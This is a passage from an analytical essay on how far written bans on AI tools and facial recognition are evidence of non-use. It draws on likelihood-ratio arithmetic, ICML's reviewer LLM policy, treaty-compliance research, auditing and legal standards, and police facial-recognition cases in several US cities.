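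The evidence from Bao and colleagues supports the claim that blocking a service by country left a great deal of use in place, which is narrower than their conclusion that the restrictions were ineffective in science. People could buy accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers, so the block mainly made use more expensive rather than preventing it. Users also had less to lose than under ICML's ban. A reviewer caught by the hidden phrases could have her own paper rejected, while OpenAI's main sanction against a scientist in Beijing was to close an account that she could replace.

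## How far a ban should change an estimate of use

The ICML figures are good enough to calculate how much a real ban should change an outsider's estimate of the chance that a reviewer used AI. A likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence against use. The calculation applies the rates that Kim and colleagues measured to two groups of 1,000, one under the ban and one under limited permission.

| Step | Survey (reviewers) | Classifier, randomised groups (reviews) |
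|---|---|---|
| Under the ban: AI, no AI | 225, 775 | 518, 482 |
| Under permission: AI, no AI | 915, 85 | 646, 354 |
| Odds before learning the policy | 1,140 ÷ 860 = 1.33 | 1,164 ÷ 836 = 1.39 |
| Odds after learning of the ban | 225 ÷ 775 = 0.29 | 518 ÷ 482 = 1.07 |
| Likelihood ratio (after ÷ before) | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Calculating the ratio from its definition gives the same result. In the survey column, 225 of the 1,140 users (19.7 percent) and 775 of the 860 non-users (90.1 percent) worked under the ban, and 19.7 ÷ 90.1 is 0.22.

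The classifier column measures AI-written text in reviews rather than people's use of AI, so a reviewer who had a chatbot draft one of five reviews would count mostly as a non-user. The 0.77 therefore describes how far the ban should change the odds that a given review contains AI wording. It is also uncertain, because the data fit an effect of about 7 to 19 percentage points, which gives ratios from roughly 0.87 to 0.68.

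The two ratios lead to very different estimates. A starting estimate of 60 percent corresponds to odds of 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 0.22 lowers the estimate to 25 percent, while multiplying them by 0.77 lowers it only to 54 percent.

The survey ratio probably overstates how much other bans reduce use. Its figures are affected by under-reporting and self-selection, and it compares a ban with explicit permission, whereas many organisations without a ban have no rule at all. ICML gave its area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, no specific guidance on LLMs, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey (47 percent) had used one. Replacing the permissive group's 91.5 percent with that rate gives a ratio of 0.55. Area chairs do different work from reviewers, so this check is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap in the survey comes from permission encouraging use.

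The ratio also depends on how common the ban is. At ICML, 63 percent of reviewers were under it. Anyone who knew that would already have allowed for the ban in their starting estimate, so learning that a particular reviewer was under it would multiply the odds by 0.31 instead of 0.22.

### Any use and the amount of use

Even if each person in an organisation is unlikely to break a ban, it can be almost certain that somebody does. If each of a firm's 100 people independently has a 1.5 percent chance of breaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or 22 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is 78 percent. If each person's chance is 22.5 percent, the chance that nobody breaks the ban is less than one in 100 billion.

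The expected number of rule-breakers is 1.5 in the first firm and 22.5 in the second. The second has fifteen times as much forbidden use, but a manager who asks only whether anyone uses AI would get the answer "probably" in the first firm and "certainly" in the second. That manager could cut use by more than nine tenths and barely notice an improvement.

The chance that someone breaks a ban depends as much on how many people it covers as on how likely each person is to comply. If each person has a 1.5 percent chance of breaking it, a team of ten has a 14 percent chance of at least one breach, and a company of 1,000 is practically certain to have one. For a firm of 100 to have a 95 percent chance of no breaches, each person's probability would have to be below about 1 in 1,950. Few written rules achieve that, so a large organisation's claim of zero use needs much better support than the existence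 of a policy.

These sums assume that each person decides alone, but people copy their colleagues, as Austin's detectives did when they recommended the same officer in Leander to each other. In an extreme case, the 100 staff work in ten teams of ten, and the members of each team have a 1.5 percent chance of breaking the ban together and otherwise all keep to it. The expected number of rule-breakers is still 1.5, but the chance of at least one breach falls from 78 to 14 percent, and any breach involves at least ten people.

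If breaches cluster within teams, an inspector learns more by spreading checks across teams than by making the same number of checks in one team. In the extreme case, where either everyone in a team breaks the ban or no one does, checking one person from each of ten teams reveals as much as checking all 100 people. A single confirmed breach should also raise the estimated chance of a breach much more for that person's close colleagues than for everyone else.

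### The argument that a ban is evidence of use

As in the invented towns whose councils legislated after a scandal, a ban can also be evidence of use. The argument for treating it that way has three premises:

1. People seldom write a rule against something that nobody does or is likely to do.
2. Among otherwise similar organisations, those with more use are therefore more likely to adopt a ban.
3. The ban leaves enough of that use in place for the adopters still to have more of it than the others.

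If all three are true, learning of a ban should raise an estimate of current use.

The first premise is usually right, but something people are "likely to do" may not have happened yet. Easthampton banned facial recognition although, according to a sponsor of the ban, the city had never used it. Rules are also easy to copy, so an employer that adopts a standard handbook may forbid a dozen practices that none of its staff have considered.

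The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Even if every ban responds to a real worry, the heaviest users may be the ones best able to prevent a ban, because they have the most to lose. The Los Angeles police restricted commercial facial recognition after reporters asked about hundreds of searches, which supports the premise. San Francisco's police were not using the software when the ban passed, which is evidence against it. An outsider therefore needs to know what prompted a particular ban.

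The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. If a ban removes a fraction r of the use, the adopters will still have more use than other organisations only if

adopters' rate before the ban × (1 − r) > rate in organisations without a ban

A weak ban can be evidence of use more easily than a strong one. Suppose 40 percent of staff use a tool where there is no ban. If bans remove a fifth of use, more than 50 percent of staff at the employers that adopted one must have used the tool beforehand for the ban to be evidence of use. If bans remove half, that share must have been above 80 percent. If bans remove nine tenths, it would have to have been above 400 percent, which is impossible.

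Without the third premise, the argument supports a conclusion only about past use.

### Repeated laws in the late Roman Empire

A repeated rule seems to be even better evidence of disobedience than a rule issued once, since nobody should need to repeat a rule that people follow. Historians of the late Roman Empire disagree about this inference. Emperors repeatedly legislated on the same subjects, and both they and their subjects complained that people were not obeying the laws.

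*Law and Empire in Late Antiquity* (Harries, 1999) challenges the usual reading of this evidence. According to its chapter *The efficacy of law*, historians have generally assumed that people widely disobeyed, ignored or circumvented late Roman law. They took their lead from the emperors' own rhetoric about corrupt officials and judges, and the picture fitted the idea of an empire in decline.

Harries objects partly to how historians treat the surviving texts. Most of the laws survive as extracts in official collections, without the circumstances that produced them. A law that applied to the whole empire may have been a response to a single incident, so it can't show how common or serious the problem was. Repetition doesn't show that earlier laws had failed either. Harries writes that "Repeated laws were laws that worked." According to the book's *Conclusion*, repetition shows that citizens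 wanted to know the law on a subject and probably wanted to enforce it.

The older view assumes that emperors would rarely repeat a law that people obeyed, but Harries gives a reason why they might. If emperors repeated 60 percent of the widely disobeyed laws and 40 percent of the others, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, and repetition would raise a 50 percent estimate of widespread disobedience to 60 percent. The ratio could fall below 1, because people may stop asking about a law that everyone ignores.

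The argument doesn't fully support the slogan, though. A citizen usually wants to enforce a law against somebody, so frequent requests imply frequent disputes about breaches. A law can be useful to the people who invoke it even if many others break it, so repetition is better evidence that a law still mattered than that people obeyed it.

The same caution applies when an employer reminds staff for the third time not to put client data into chatbots. The reminder may follow a leak, but it may also go out every January or whenever new employees join. San Francisco's new rules on licence-plate cameras are easier to interpret because a city commission had published the problems that led to them. Without such an explanation, repeated reminders show that somebody still cares about the rule, but they are weak evidence of anything else.

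### Constraining and screening

Even if organisations with bans use AI less, the bans may not be the reason. Political scientists have long debated the same problem with international treaties. Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign. This could be because treaties constrain them, or because treaties screen them, meaning that the countries willing to sign would have behaved that way anyway.

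In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted most of the findings of scholars who had observed high compliance with little enforcement, but rejected their conclusion that punishment was largely unnecessary. They explained why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

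Governments can similarly choose treaties that require little change. Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as the extent to which it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done. They modeled two countries with 100 percent tariffs. If a treaty cuts those tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either country from cheating. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

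A ban on a tool that nobody wants is like an easy piece of music: perfect compliance is no great achievement.

The dispute over how much of the good behaviour is due to screening centred on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current international transactions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent). Ignoring selection would mean attributing the whole 50-point difference to the treaty.

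In a study published in 2000, Beth Simmons had already adjusted for economic conditions and estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein argued that this estimate was still too high, because countries also differ in ways that nobody can measure directly, such as how committed their leaders are to open markets. The timing supported this argument, since the share of eventual signers with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before it urged them to sign.

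Von Stein used a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign and later behaviour together, and allows unmeasured causes to affect both. In this model, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely for countries in their first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that selection explained 31 to 95 percent of the effect in the standard model, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions.

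Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both affect which governments sign and constrain those that do. If breaking a treaty has serious consequences, mainly governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the same consequences will discourage them from breaking it later. A government that removes its restrictions to prepare for signing may also be responding to the treaty, in which case some of the change before the signature is part of the treaty's effect.

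Simmons and Hopkins also found that von Stein's model included a variable that perfectly identified countries that had already signed, which made its estimates unreliable however much data it used. When they reran the model without correcting for selection, the estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correction. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each one adjusted for time.

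Simmons and Hopkins matched countries that signed with similar countries that did not. They found suitable matches for 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, and estimated that signing made restrictions 24.2 points less likely in the following year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's original 27. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, although Simmons and Hopkins tried to capture political will through policies such as openness to foreign capital. The size of the treaty's effect remains uncertain, but both sides agree that the countries that signed were already different from those that did not.

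A ban that somebody chose is stronger evidence about their behaviour than a ban that somebody else imposed on them. Random assignment at ICML made it possible to compare the two. Among reviewers who got the policy they preferred, a classifier found signs of AI in 41 percent of reviews under the ban and 71 percent under permission. Assuming groups of equal size, those figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.55, compared with 0.77 for the randomised groups.

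Someone who only wants to predict use should count both the ban's own effect (constraint) and the low interest in the tool that may have preceded it (screening). A council deciding whether to copy another city's ban should count only constraint, because copying the text won't reproduce the other police force's lack of interest in the tool.

Screening is also less durable. Von Stein warned that if the conditions that led a country to sign change, the legal commitment may do little to keep it compliant. A force that gave up facial recognition when the software was poor may want it back once the software improves, a new chief arrives or a notorious crime goes unsolved. The reason to expect compliance would then be gone, even though the ban's text was the same.

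### Facts that raise or lower a ban's weight

Six facts about the setting do most to determine how much a ban should lower an estimate of use.

| Fact | The ban is stronger evidence of non-use if | It is weaker evidence if |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Few people want the tool | The tool saves people hours of work |
| Substitutes | There is no other way to get the same result | A colleague, another agency or a personal phone can provide it |
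| Visibility | A breach leaves a record that outsiders see | A breach looks like ordinary work |
| Penalties applied | Known breaches have led to punishment | Known breaches have had no consequences |
| Technical blocking | The block covers every practical route | The block covers only office computers |
| Time | Any transition period is over and someone still enforces the rule | The ban is still being phased in, or has been forgotten |

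Demand for a tool affects the estimate twice. It raises the starting odds of use, and it gives people more reason to break the ban, which weakens the ban as evidence against use. Someone who has already assumed that almost everyone wants the tool should not raise the starting odds again for the same reason. The argument of Downs and colleagues also implies that demand and penalties have to be judged together, since a penalty large enough to enforce a rule that is easy to follow may be far too small for one that is hard to follow.

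A high chance of discovery can deter rule-breaking even without penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticised, argued that it deters countries from breaking a treaty because it reduces what they can expect to gain. This makes sense for a country that wants to cheat secretly on an arms agreement. It applies less well to an office worker who uses AI to write a report, because she has the finished report and the time she saved whether or not her manager later finds out.

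A record with no penalties is hard to interpret, because it may mean that nobody broke the rule. The useful figure is the share of discovered breaches that led to punishment. San Francisco has not said whether it disciplined anyone after known breaches, which is more worrying than an empty disciplinary record in a town with no known breaches.

Technical blocks and detection tools also lose value as people learn about them. Several reviewers and area chairs in Kim and colleagues' survey praised ICML's hidden phrases but considered them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. Others suggested that conferences provide an approved LLM and log its use. That would reduce demand for forbidden tools and make permitted use visible, though reviewers who wanted an LLM to write the whole review would still have a reason to use a forbidden one.

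A ban's effect on use can grow or weaken over time. Lawful use should fall when a phase-out ends, as it was supposed to at the Pentagon, but attention to the ban may fade later. In von Stein's data, the share of countries with restrictions kept falling just after they signed, then rose somewhat about two years later. Detections of AI-written reviews at the cancer journals also dipped after their ban and then climbed. A recent ban can therefore be better evidence than an old one, unless someone has recently checked whether people follow the old one.

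### Two invented cases

A town police force with 30 officers banned facial recognition 18 months ago. It has never used the technology and handles few crimes with usable pictures. The only face-search service in the area belongs to the state police, who require a written request and send the town council a monthly list. The force's computers block commercial face-search sites, and the chief dismissed an officer last year for misusing another database.

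An advertising agency with 100 copywriters has banned chatbots for three years but blocks no websites. The writers have tight deadlines and their own phones, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished copy whether the writer used a chatbot. Managers have caught several people using them and done nothing.

All six facts make the town's ban stronger evidence of non-use than the agency's. An outsider might start with a 30 percent chance that the police run at least one face search this year and give the ban a ratio of 0.2, which lowers the estimate to 8 percent. The outsider might start with an 80 percent chance that a given copywriter at the agency uses AI and give that ban a ratio of 0.9, which lowers the estimate only to 78 percent. These ratios are judgements, not measurements, but even large changes to them would leave the two estimates far apart.

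The list is less reliable when one fact changes. Suppose the sheriff of a neighbouring county buys Clearview AI and offers to run pictures for friends in the town's force. The force's website blocks and the state police's monthly list are still in place, but neither covers searches run by the sheriff. If the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the estimate goes back up to 23 percent. Someone who counted favourable facts would still score the ban five out of six.

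At the agency, blocking chatbots on company laptops would improve the score but probably change little, because the writers could use their phones. An approved chatbot that did the job well might prevent many more breaches. It would not reduce total AI use and might increase it, so it would be an improvement only if the client cares about unapproved tools rather than AI-written copy.

An easy substitute can cancel the value of both good records and technical blocks, so the six facts can't be scored separately and added up. An outsider should instead look for the easiest remaining route to the tool and ask which of the other facts apply to it.

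### When the records stop

Outsiders often have good evidence of a practice up to a certain date and nothing afterwards. In New Orleans, the emails that show officers asking Project NOLA for help end in November 2025. Stanley argued in April 2026 that it was reasonable to presume the practice was continuing "in the absence of indications to the contrary".

A simple formula, the rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how strong such a presumption should be. If a practice has lasted n months, and there is no other information about how likely it is to stop, then

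chance that it lasts another m months = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

The formula treats every possible monthly survival rate as equally likely at the start. Based on only the seven months of the official pause, the chance that the requests continued for another five months, until April 2026, is 8 ÷ 13, or 62 percent. Counting about two years of use instead, back to 2023, raises it to 83 percent. By December 2026, 13 months after the last emails, the two estimates fall to 38 and 66 percent.

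Other facts can then move the estimate. The police were apparently never ordered to stop. According to one of the last emails, the police chief had visited Project NOLA's founder the day before, and things had gone well. The department's relationship with the founder is also older than the facial recognition. Current Affairs notes that in 2015 a police spokesman said the operators at the department's command desk all knew him. These facts make continued use more likely, although the 2015 contacts concerned ordinary video.

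The missing records are weaker evidence. The department has not released anything to search, so no search has come up empty. How much its silence should change the estimate depends on whether a department that had stopped would have been more willing to answer. If the chance of silence were 80 percent with the practice continuing and 50 percent after it had stopped, the likelihood ratio would be 1.6, which would raise an estimate of 62 percent to 72 percent. If the department is slow with all requests, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should barely change.

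Stanley also counts the department's refusal to call the requests "use" as support for the presumption. The refusal suggests that managers saw no breach to correct, which removes one reason for the requests to stop. But the department would probably give the same answer about past requests if officers had since stopped making them, so the refusal adds only a little support.

A case from Stanley's own article shows that it can be wrong to presume a practice is continuing, even when no ban has intervened. In 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, put live facial recognition on the streets of a busy neighbourhood. The ACLU obtained the system's logs and found many errors and no correct identification of anyone in the police database. The department then admitted that it had not used the software for months because it did not work.

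Tampa's officers had little reason to continue, whereas Project NOLA's cameras had helped New Orleans police make dozens of arrests. The presumption of continued use is therefore stronger in New Orleans, but only for the claim that some officers were still sending requests. Two detectives with reactivated accounts would be enough to make that claim true, so it doesn't show how many officers continued.

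## How auditors, courts and regulators treat written policies

Outsiders can only estimate whether New Orleans officers still send photos to Project NOLA, because nobody with access to the records has checked and published the answer. Sampson (2026), a former UK biometrics commissioner, makes a broader point in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, arguing that the more police can do with biometric technology, the more they will have to assure the public about what they are not doing with it. Auditors, prosecutors and data protection regulators have long had to decide what counts as such assurance, and they generally want more than a written rule.

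### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* covers audits of internal controls over financial reporting, which are procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. A rule that two managers must approve every large payment is one such control. The standard doesn't address AI, but its tests can be adapted to a chatbot ban, because that is also an instruction that staff may or may not follow.

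Auditors test a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would do its job when competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually carry it out that way. For a council that wants no face searches at all, Somerville's ban is better designed than Northampton's because it also covers information from other people's systems. Neither text shows what officers in those cities do. A control can also operate exactly as written and achieve very little, as when an employer blocks one chatbot perfectly but overlooks ten others.

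The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. At a law firm that blocks chatbots on its laptops, an auditor could:

- ask the IT manager whether the block is switched on (inquiry);
- watch the manager try to open a chatbot (observation);
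- read the firewall settings and the list of blocked attempts (inspection);
- sit down at an ordinary lawyer's laptop and try a dozen chatbots herself (re-performance, or as close to it as a block allows).

Inquiry, which means asking people about a control, is never enough on its own to conclude that the control works. For example, 69 public bodies wrongly denied using Clearview AI, though most of their spokespeople may have believed what they said. Someone who only reads a policy on a website has even less evidence, because they haven't asked anyone about it.

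Showing that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than showing that it works, largely because of how sampling works. Suppose a police force requires a supervisor to approve every face search, and an auditor checks a random sample from the log. If 5 percent of all searches lacked approval, the chance that 59 sampled searches would all have it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. So if all 59 were approved, she can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one search in 20 lacked approval. To lower that limit to one in 100, she needs a sample of 299, all approved. But if four of the first ten lack approval, she can stop and conclude that the control is failing, because that would happen only about once in 1,000 tries if the true rate were 5 percent.

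The calculation covers only logged searches. A required approval leaves a record when someone gives it, but a ban leaves nothing to sample when people obey it, and people who break it have good reason to keep their searches out of the log. An auditor can partly address this with what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its origin through every step until it reaches the company's records. The auditor uses the same documents and software as staff and asks them what the rules require. An auditor who had followed a few robbery photos through Austin's police department this way might well have found the emails to Leander.

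Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors can judge a control effective despite individual deviations, because controls provide reasonable assurance rather than certainty. By that test, San Francisco's five reported searches would not by themselves establish whether its policy was effective.

A clean record doesn't show that a control is sound. The severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will fail to prevent or detect an error, and on how large the error could be, not on whether an error has already happened. A city's ban can therefore be seriously weak before anyone has found a breach.

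Tests also provide stronger evidence when they cover a longer period or are done close to the date of the auditor's opinion. If testing stopped months earlier, the auditor has to decide what further evidence she needs for the gap, based on how strong the earlier results were, how long the gap is and whether anything important has changed. If these factors all suggest low risk, asking staff may be enough. It would not be enough in New Orleans, where officers had kept sending photos during an official pause.

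Accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which software suppliers commission to reassure customers about security and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months. A supplier that promises not to train AI models on its customers' files could obtain a Type 1 report soon after writing the rule. Even with a Type 2 report, the customer needs to check that the accountant tested controls for this promise.

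### Prosecutors, courts and the burden of proof

US prosecutors consult the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when they decide how to treat a company whose employees may have broken the law. The guidance's three main questions are whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. Department policy distinguishes an effective programme from a "paper program".

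In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may now ask what controls a company has to keep its AI use to the intended purposes, how it monitors that use and enforces accountability for it, and how it trains employees. A company that handed over only its AI policy would answer part of the first main question and neither of the other two. The guidance also resembles the auditing standard in that prosecutors are not supposed to treat misconduct alone as proof that a programme failed. They also look at whether the company found the problem itself and what it changed afterwards. However, they ask these questions only once they suspect an offence, so most companies with a paper programme will never have to answer them.

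Federal Rule of Evidence 406 allows evidence of an organisation's routine practice to prove that it followed that practice on a particular day. If a defendant argues that detectives found her through an undisclosed face search, and the police reply that their policy forbids such searches, the policy shows what the detectives were supposed to do. To show a routine practice, the department would need evidence of regular conduct, such as testimony from someone who had handled hundreds of similar cases, or a fair sample of the files. The advisory committee that drafted the rule named adequacy of sampling and uniformity of response as key factors.

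A court may let the jury see a written policy, especially if a witness can testify that staff followed it. But it is hard to prove that people routinely don't do something. A hotel clerk can testify that she posts the receipts every evening, whereas a police captain who testifies that his officers never run face searches has to know every way they could have run one. Captain Thunberg of Chula Vista was sure about his officers and was wrong. Even if a court admits evidence of a routine, the jury may decide that officers departed from it in the case at hand.

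Article 5(2) of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, makes an organisation that controls personal data responsible for following the law's principles and requires it to be able to show that it does. This duty was the basis for the French penalty against Clearview, which sent no proof of compliance. Article 24 includes data protection policies among the measures an organisation should take where proportionate, but it refers to their "implementation". If a regulator asks a hospital how it knows that staff keep patients' records out of chatbots, the hospital needs evidence beyond the policy itself.

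An organisation that can't demonstrate compliance has broken Article 5(2) of the GDPR, whether or not anyone misused the data. This rule helps regulators who have to act without access to the organisation's computers. But, as in Clearview's case, the missing proof is weaker evidence of what actually happened than it is of a breach of Article 5(2).

### Federal agencies that did not know

In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned a facial recognition system or used somebody else's, and 14 used systems from outside the federal government, such as those of state police forces or Clearview. Thirteen of those 14 did not track which outside systems their employees used.

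The 13 agencies that did not know about their employees' use of outside systems were fewer than a third of those surveyed, though people sometimes say "most agencies did not know". They were nearly all of the agencies for which the question mattered. One agency first told the GAO that its employees did not use outside systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. The other figures came mainly from agencies' own answers, so the true number of users may have been higher. The GAO recommended that the 13 agencies start tracking outside systems and assess the risks of using them.

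A second GAO report, in September 2023, looked at seven agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. All seven had begun using facial recognition services without requiring any training, and the six with usable data ran about 60,000 searches with no training requirement in place. The FBI recommended training to its staff, but only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service, about 5 percent, had completed it.

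### New York's police

New York's police department is allowed to use facial recognition, so it is more useful to compare its conduct with its own written limits. The department's February 2026 policy describes software that compares a picture with a gallery of arrest and parole photos. The previous version prohibited comparisons with any other images unless one of three senior officials approved it in a specific case for a reason they could state, according to a letter from the city's main public defence organisation, the Legal Aid Society (2025). A colleague must also look at each match, and a supervisor must approve it, before detectives receive it.

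The city's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the police, published a review on 17 November 2026. The police department's Facial Identification Section had run about 26,000 searches in 2025, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which relays the figure from the trade press. CaraComp sells face-comparison software. In a different unit, the Intelligence Division, about a third of searches had gone without the required supervisor's review.

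The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* explains that the watchdog nevertheless found the police largely complied with the POST Act, the city's 2020 surveillance law. The act requires the department to publish policies on how it uses surveillance tools, but a department can publish a satisfactory policy and then fail to follow it. Compliance with the act therefore doesn't show that the searches followed the department's policy.

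The watchdog had reached a similar verdict in its first review, in 2022. It found that the facial recognition policy "largely complies" with the act but gave "minimal information" about how the police used the technology. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reported that the watchdog had been unable to audit the department's facial recognition processes. The PCAOB's standard requires a financial auditor whose work is restricted in this way to decline to give an opinion or withdraw. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) made 15 recommendations and criticised policies that grouped several tools together, because this hindered meaningful oversight. The later review was also able to report how often a safeguard had failed.

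The Legal Aid Society alleged some of those failures in August 2025, well before the city confirmed anything. It asked the inspector general to investigate after press reports on the fire department's use of facial recognition and a wrongful arrest. It alleged that a unit of the Intelligence Division had not documented its searches properly, and that police had searched photos outside their own collection. The review's findings on supervision and record keeping support the first complaint more than the second. CaraComp mentions nearly 100 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection for searches of outside photos, so officers did use the official exception, but that count leaves out any outside searches made with no request on file.

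New York's law arguably covers a search that another agency runs at a detective's request, because it applies to surveillance technology "operated by or at the direction of" the police. Police in New Orleans, by contrast, dismissed complaints on the ground that asking someone else to run a search was not a "use".

Even the searches that a supervisor approved may not have had much scrutiny, judging by the department's record on street stops. In the first half of 2025, sergeants and lieutenants who reviewed officers' stops found 99 percent of them compliant with the rules, while the department's own audit section and a court-appointed monitor both found substantial non-compliance. A supervisor's signature doesn't show whether the review was any good, so an auditor who wanted to know would have to compare the faces herself.

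A careful comparison of faces might not have helped Trevis Williams, whose case prompted part of Legal Aid's complaint. Police arrested him in April 2025 after using facial recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6. A reviewer who sees only two face photos can't tell that one man is eight inches taller, so the design of this safeguard could allow such an arrest even if reviewers followed it perfectly. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, but Williams had spent two days in custody. Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving the technology over five years, The Chief reports.

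### Other audits, and who carries them out

In Britain, the ICO audited five police forces and found inconsistent compliance with data protection law. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the forces did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches, in which officers search a database with an existing image. The regulator wanted better records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and whom they share it with. It also told forces to ensure that images for retrospective searches come from "appropriate sources" and are not kept too long.

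The difference between the two kinds of search makes sense because a live deployment is a planned operation in a public place, often with campaigners watching, while an officer can run a retrospective search at a desk in a few minutes. Somebody who judged a force by its live deployments would probably overestimate how well it follows the rules for retrospective searches. These forces were also allowed to use the technology, so they had less to hide from the auditors than a force under a ban would have.

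The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, is allowed to use facial recognition. The inspector general of its parent department concluded that it does not properly safeguard passengers' face data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. As a result,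 applicants can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that they had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, but the gap is too wide for borderline cases to explain all of it.

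### An order of assurance

The standards and audits suggest a series of steps an organisation can take to support a claim that its staff do not use a forbidden tool, with each step adding something the earlier ones lack.

1. **Policy text.** A clear text defines what would count as a breach and when the rule took effect. Without it nobody can check anything, but by itself it is evidence mainly of what managers wanted.
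2. **Training.** Attendance records show which people heard about the rule, so that ignorance becomes a less likely reason for breaking it. They have to be records of completed training, as the FBI's 10 out of 196 shows. Training does not guarantee obedience, and in the 47-country survey trained employees admitted more inappropriate use than untrained ones.
3. **Technical blocks.** A block works on people who have forgotten the rule or disagree with it. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, provided the systems underneath it are sound. It protects only the devices and services it covers.
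4. **Retained logs.** Logs let somebody find out later what got past the block, and how often. They need to go back far enough to be useful and to be safe from editing by the people they describe. A log that links each search to an officer and a case number can also expose searches without a legitimate purpose.
5. **Independent testing.** A tester chooses the sample, tries to get round the block and looks for routes that no log covers. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider both the competence and the objectivity of anyone whose work they rely on, and not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

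This order is rough. A block that staff can get around by using their phones may be worth less than good training, and a small police force that has never owned the software might reasonably skip the block and pay for an occasional outside check. Tests also become less useful once people can predict them, so the PCAOB has auditors vary what they test and when from year to year.

An organisation's claims about AI use should depend on the evidence it has. With a policy alone, a company can say that it forbids chatbots. With six months of network logs, it can say that no company laptop connected to any of 40 named services in that time. To say that its staff do not use chatbots for client work, it would need a tester to have looked beyond the laptops, and probably an anonymous survey as well. Many companies publish this last claim when they only have a policy.

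### Objections to checking

Monitoring can itself harm people. A log of chatbot use can contain an employee's questions about her health or her plans to leave, and an employer that searches personal phones to enforce an AI policy may do more harm than the chatbots would. Collecting less data can partly address this. An employer that wants to know how common forbidden use is can survey staff using randomised response instead of reading anyone's chats. A police search log can record the officer, the time, the case number and the approval without keeping the photo, which fits both the ICO's demand for clear records and its warning about keeping images too long. A detective searching a police database also has a much weaker claim to privacy than a copywriter using her own phone, because the detective is exercising public power over somebody else. Employers will still be unable to detect some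 uses without intruding too far, and they should admit that they don't know about them.

Checks can also flag innocent people, as detectors of AI-written text sometimes do, but that is a poor reason to avoid measuring. An auditor can estimate that 10 percent of searches lacked approval without accusing anyone in particular. When a named person comes under suspicion, the organisation can look for a second kind of evidence, such as a log entry, and hear the person's explanation before deciding.

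Audits cost money too, and a town with 30 police officers can't hire a monitoring team. For company audits, the PCAOB's approach is to put most of the effort where failure would do the most damage and skip controls whose failure could not matter. Sampling keeps the basic work small. If each file takes 20 minutes, checking 59 files takes about 20 hours, and checking 299 takes about 100. Looking for use that never entered the files, as MacMillan did in Austin, is the expensive part. A town that can't afford this could ask its neighbours once a year for a list of the searches they ran on its behalf, which would take only a few letters.

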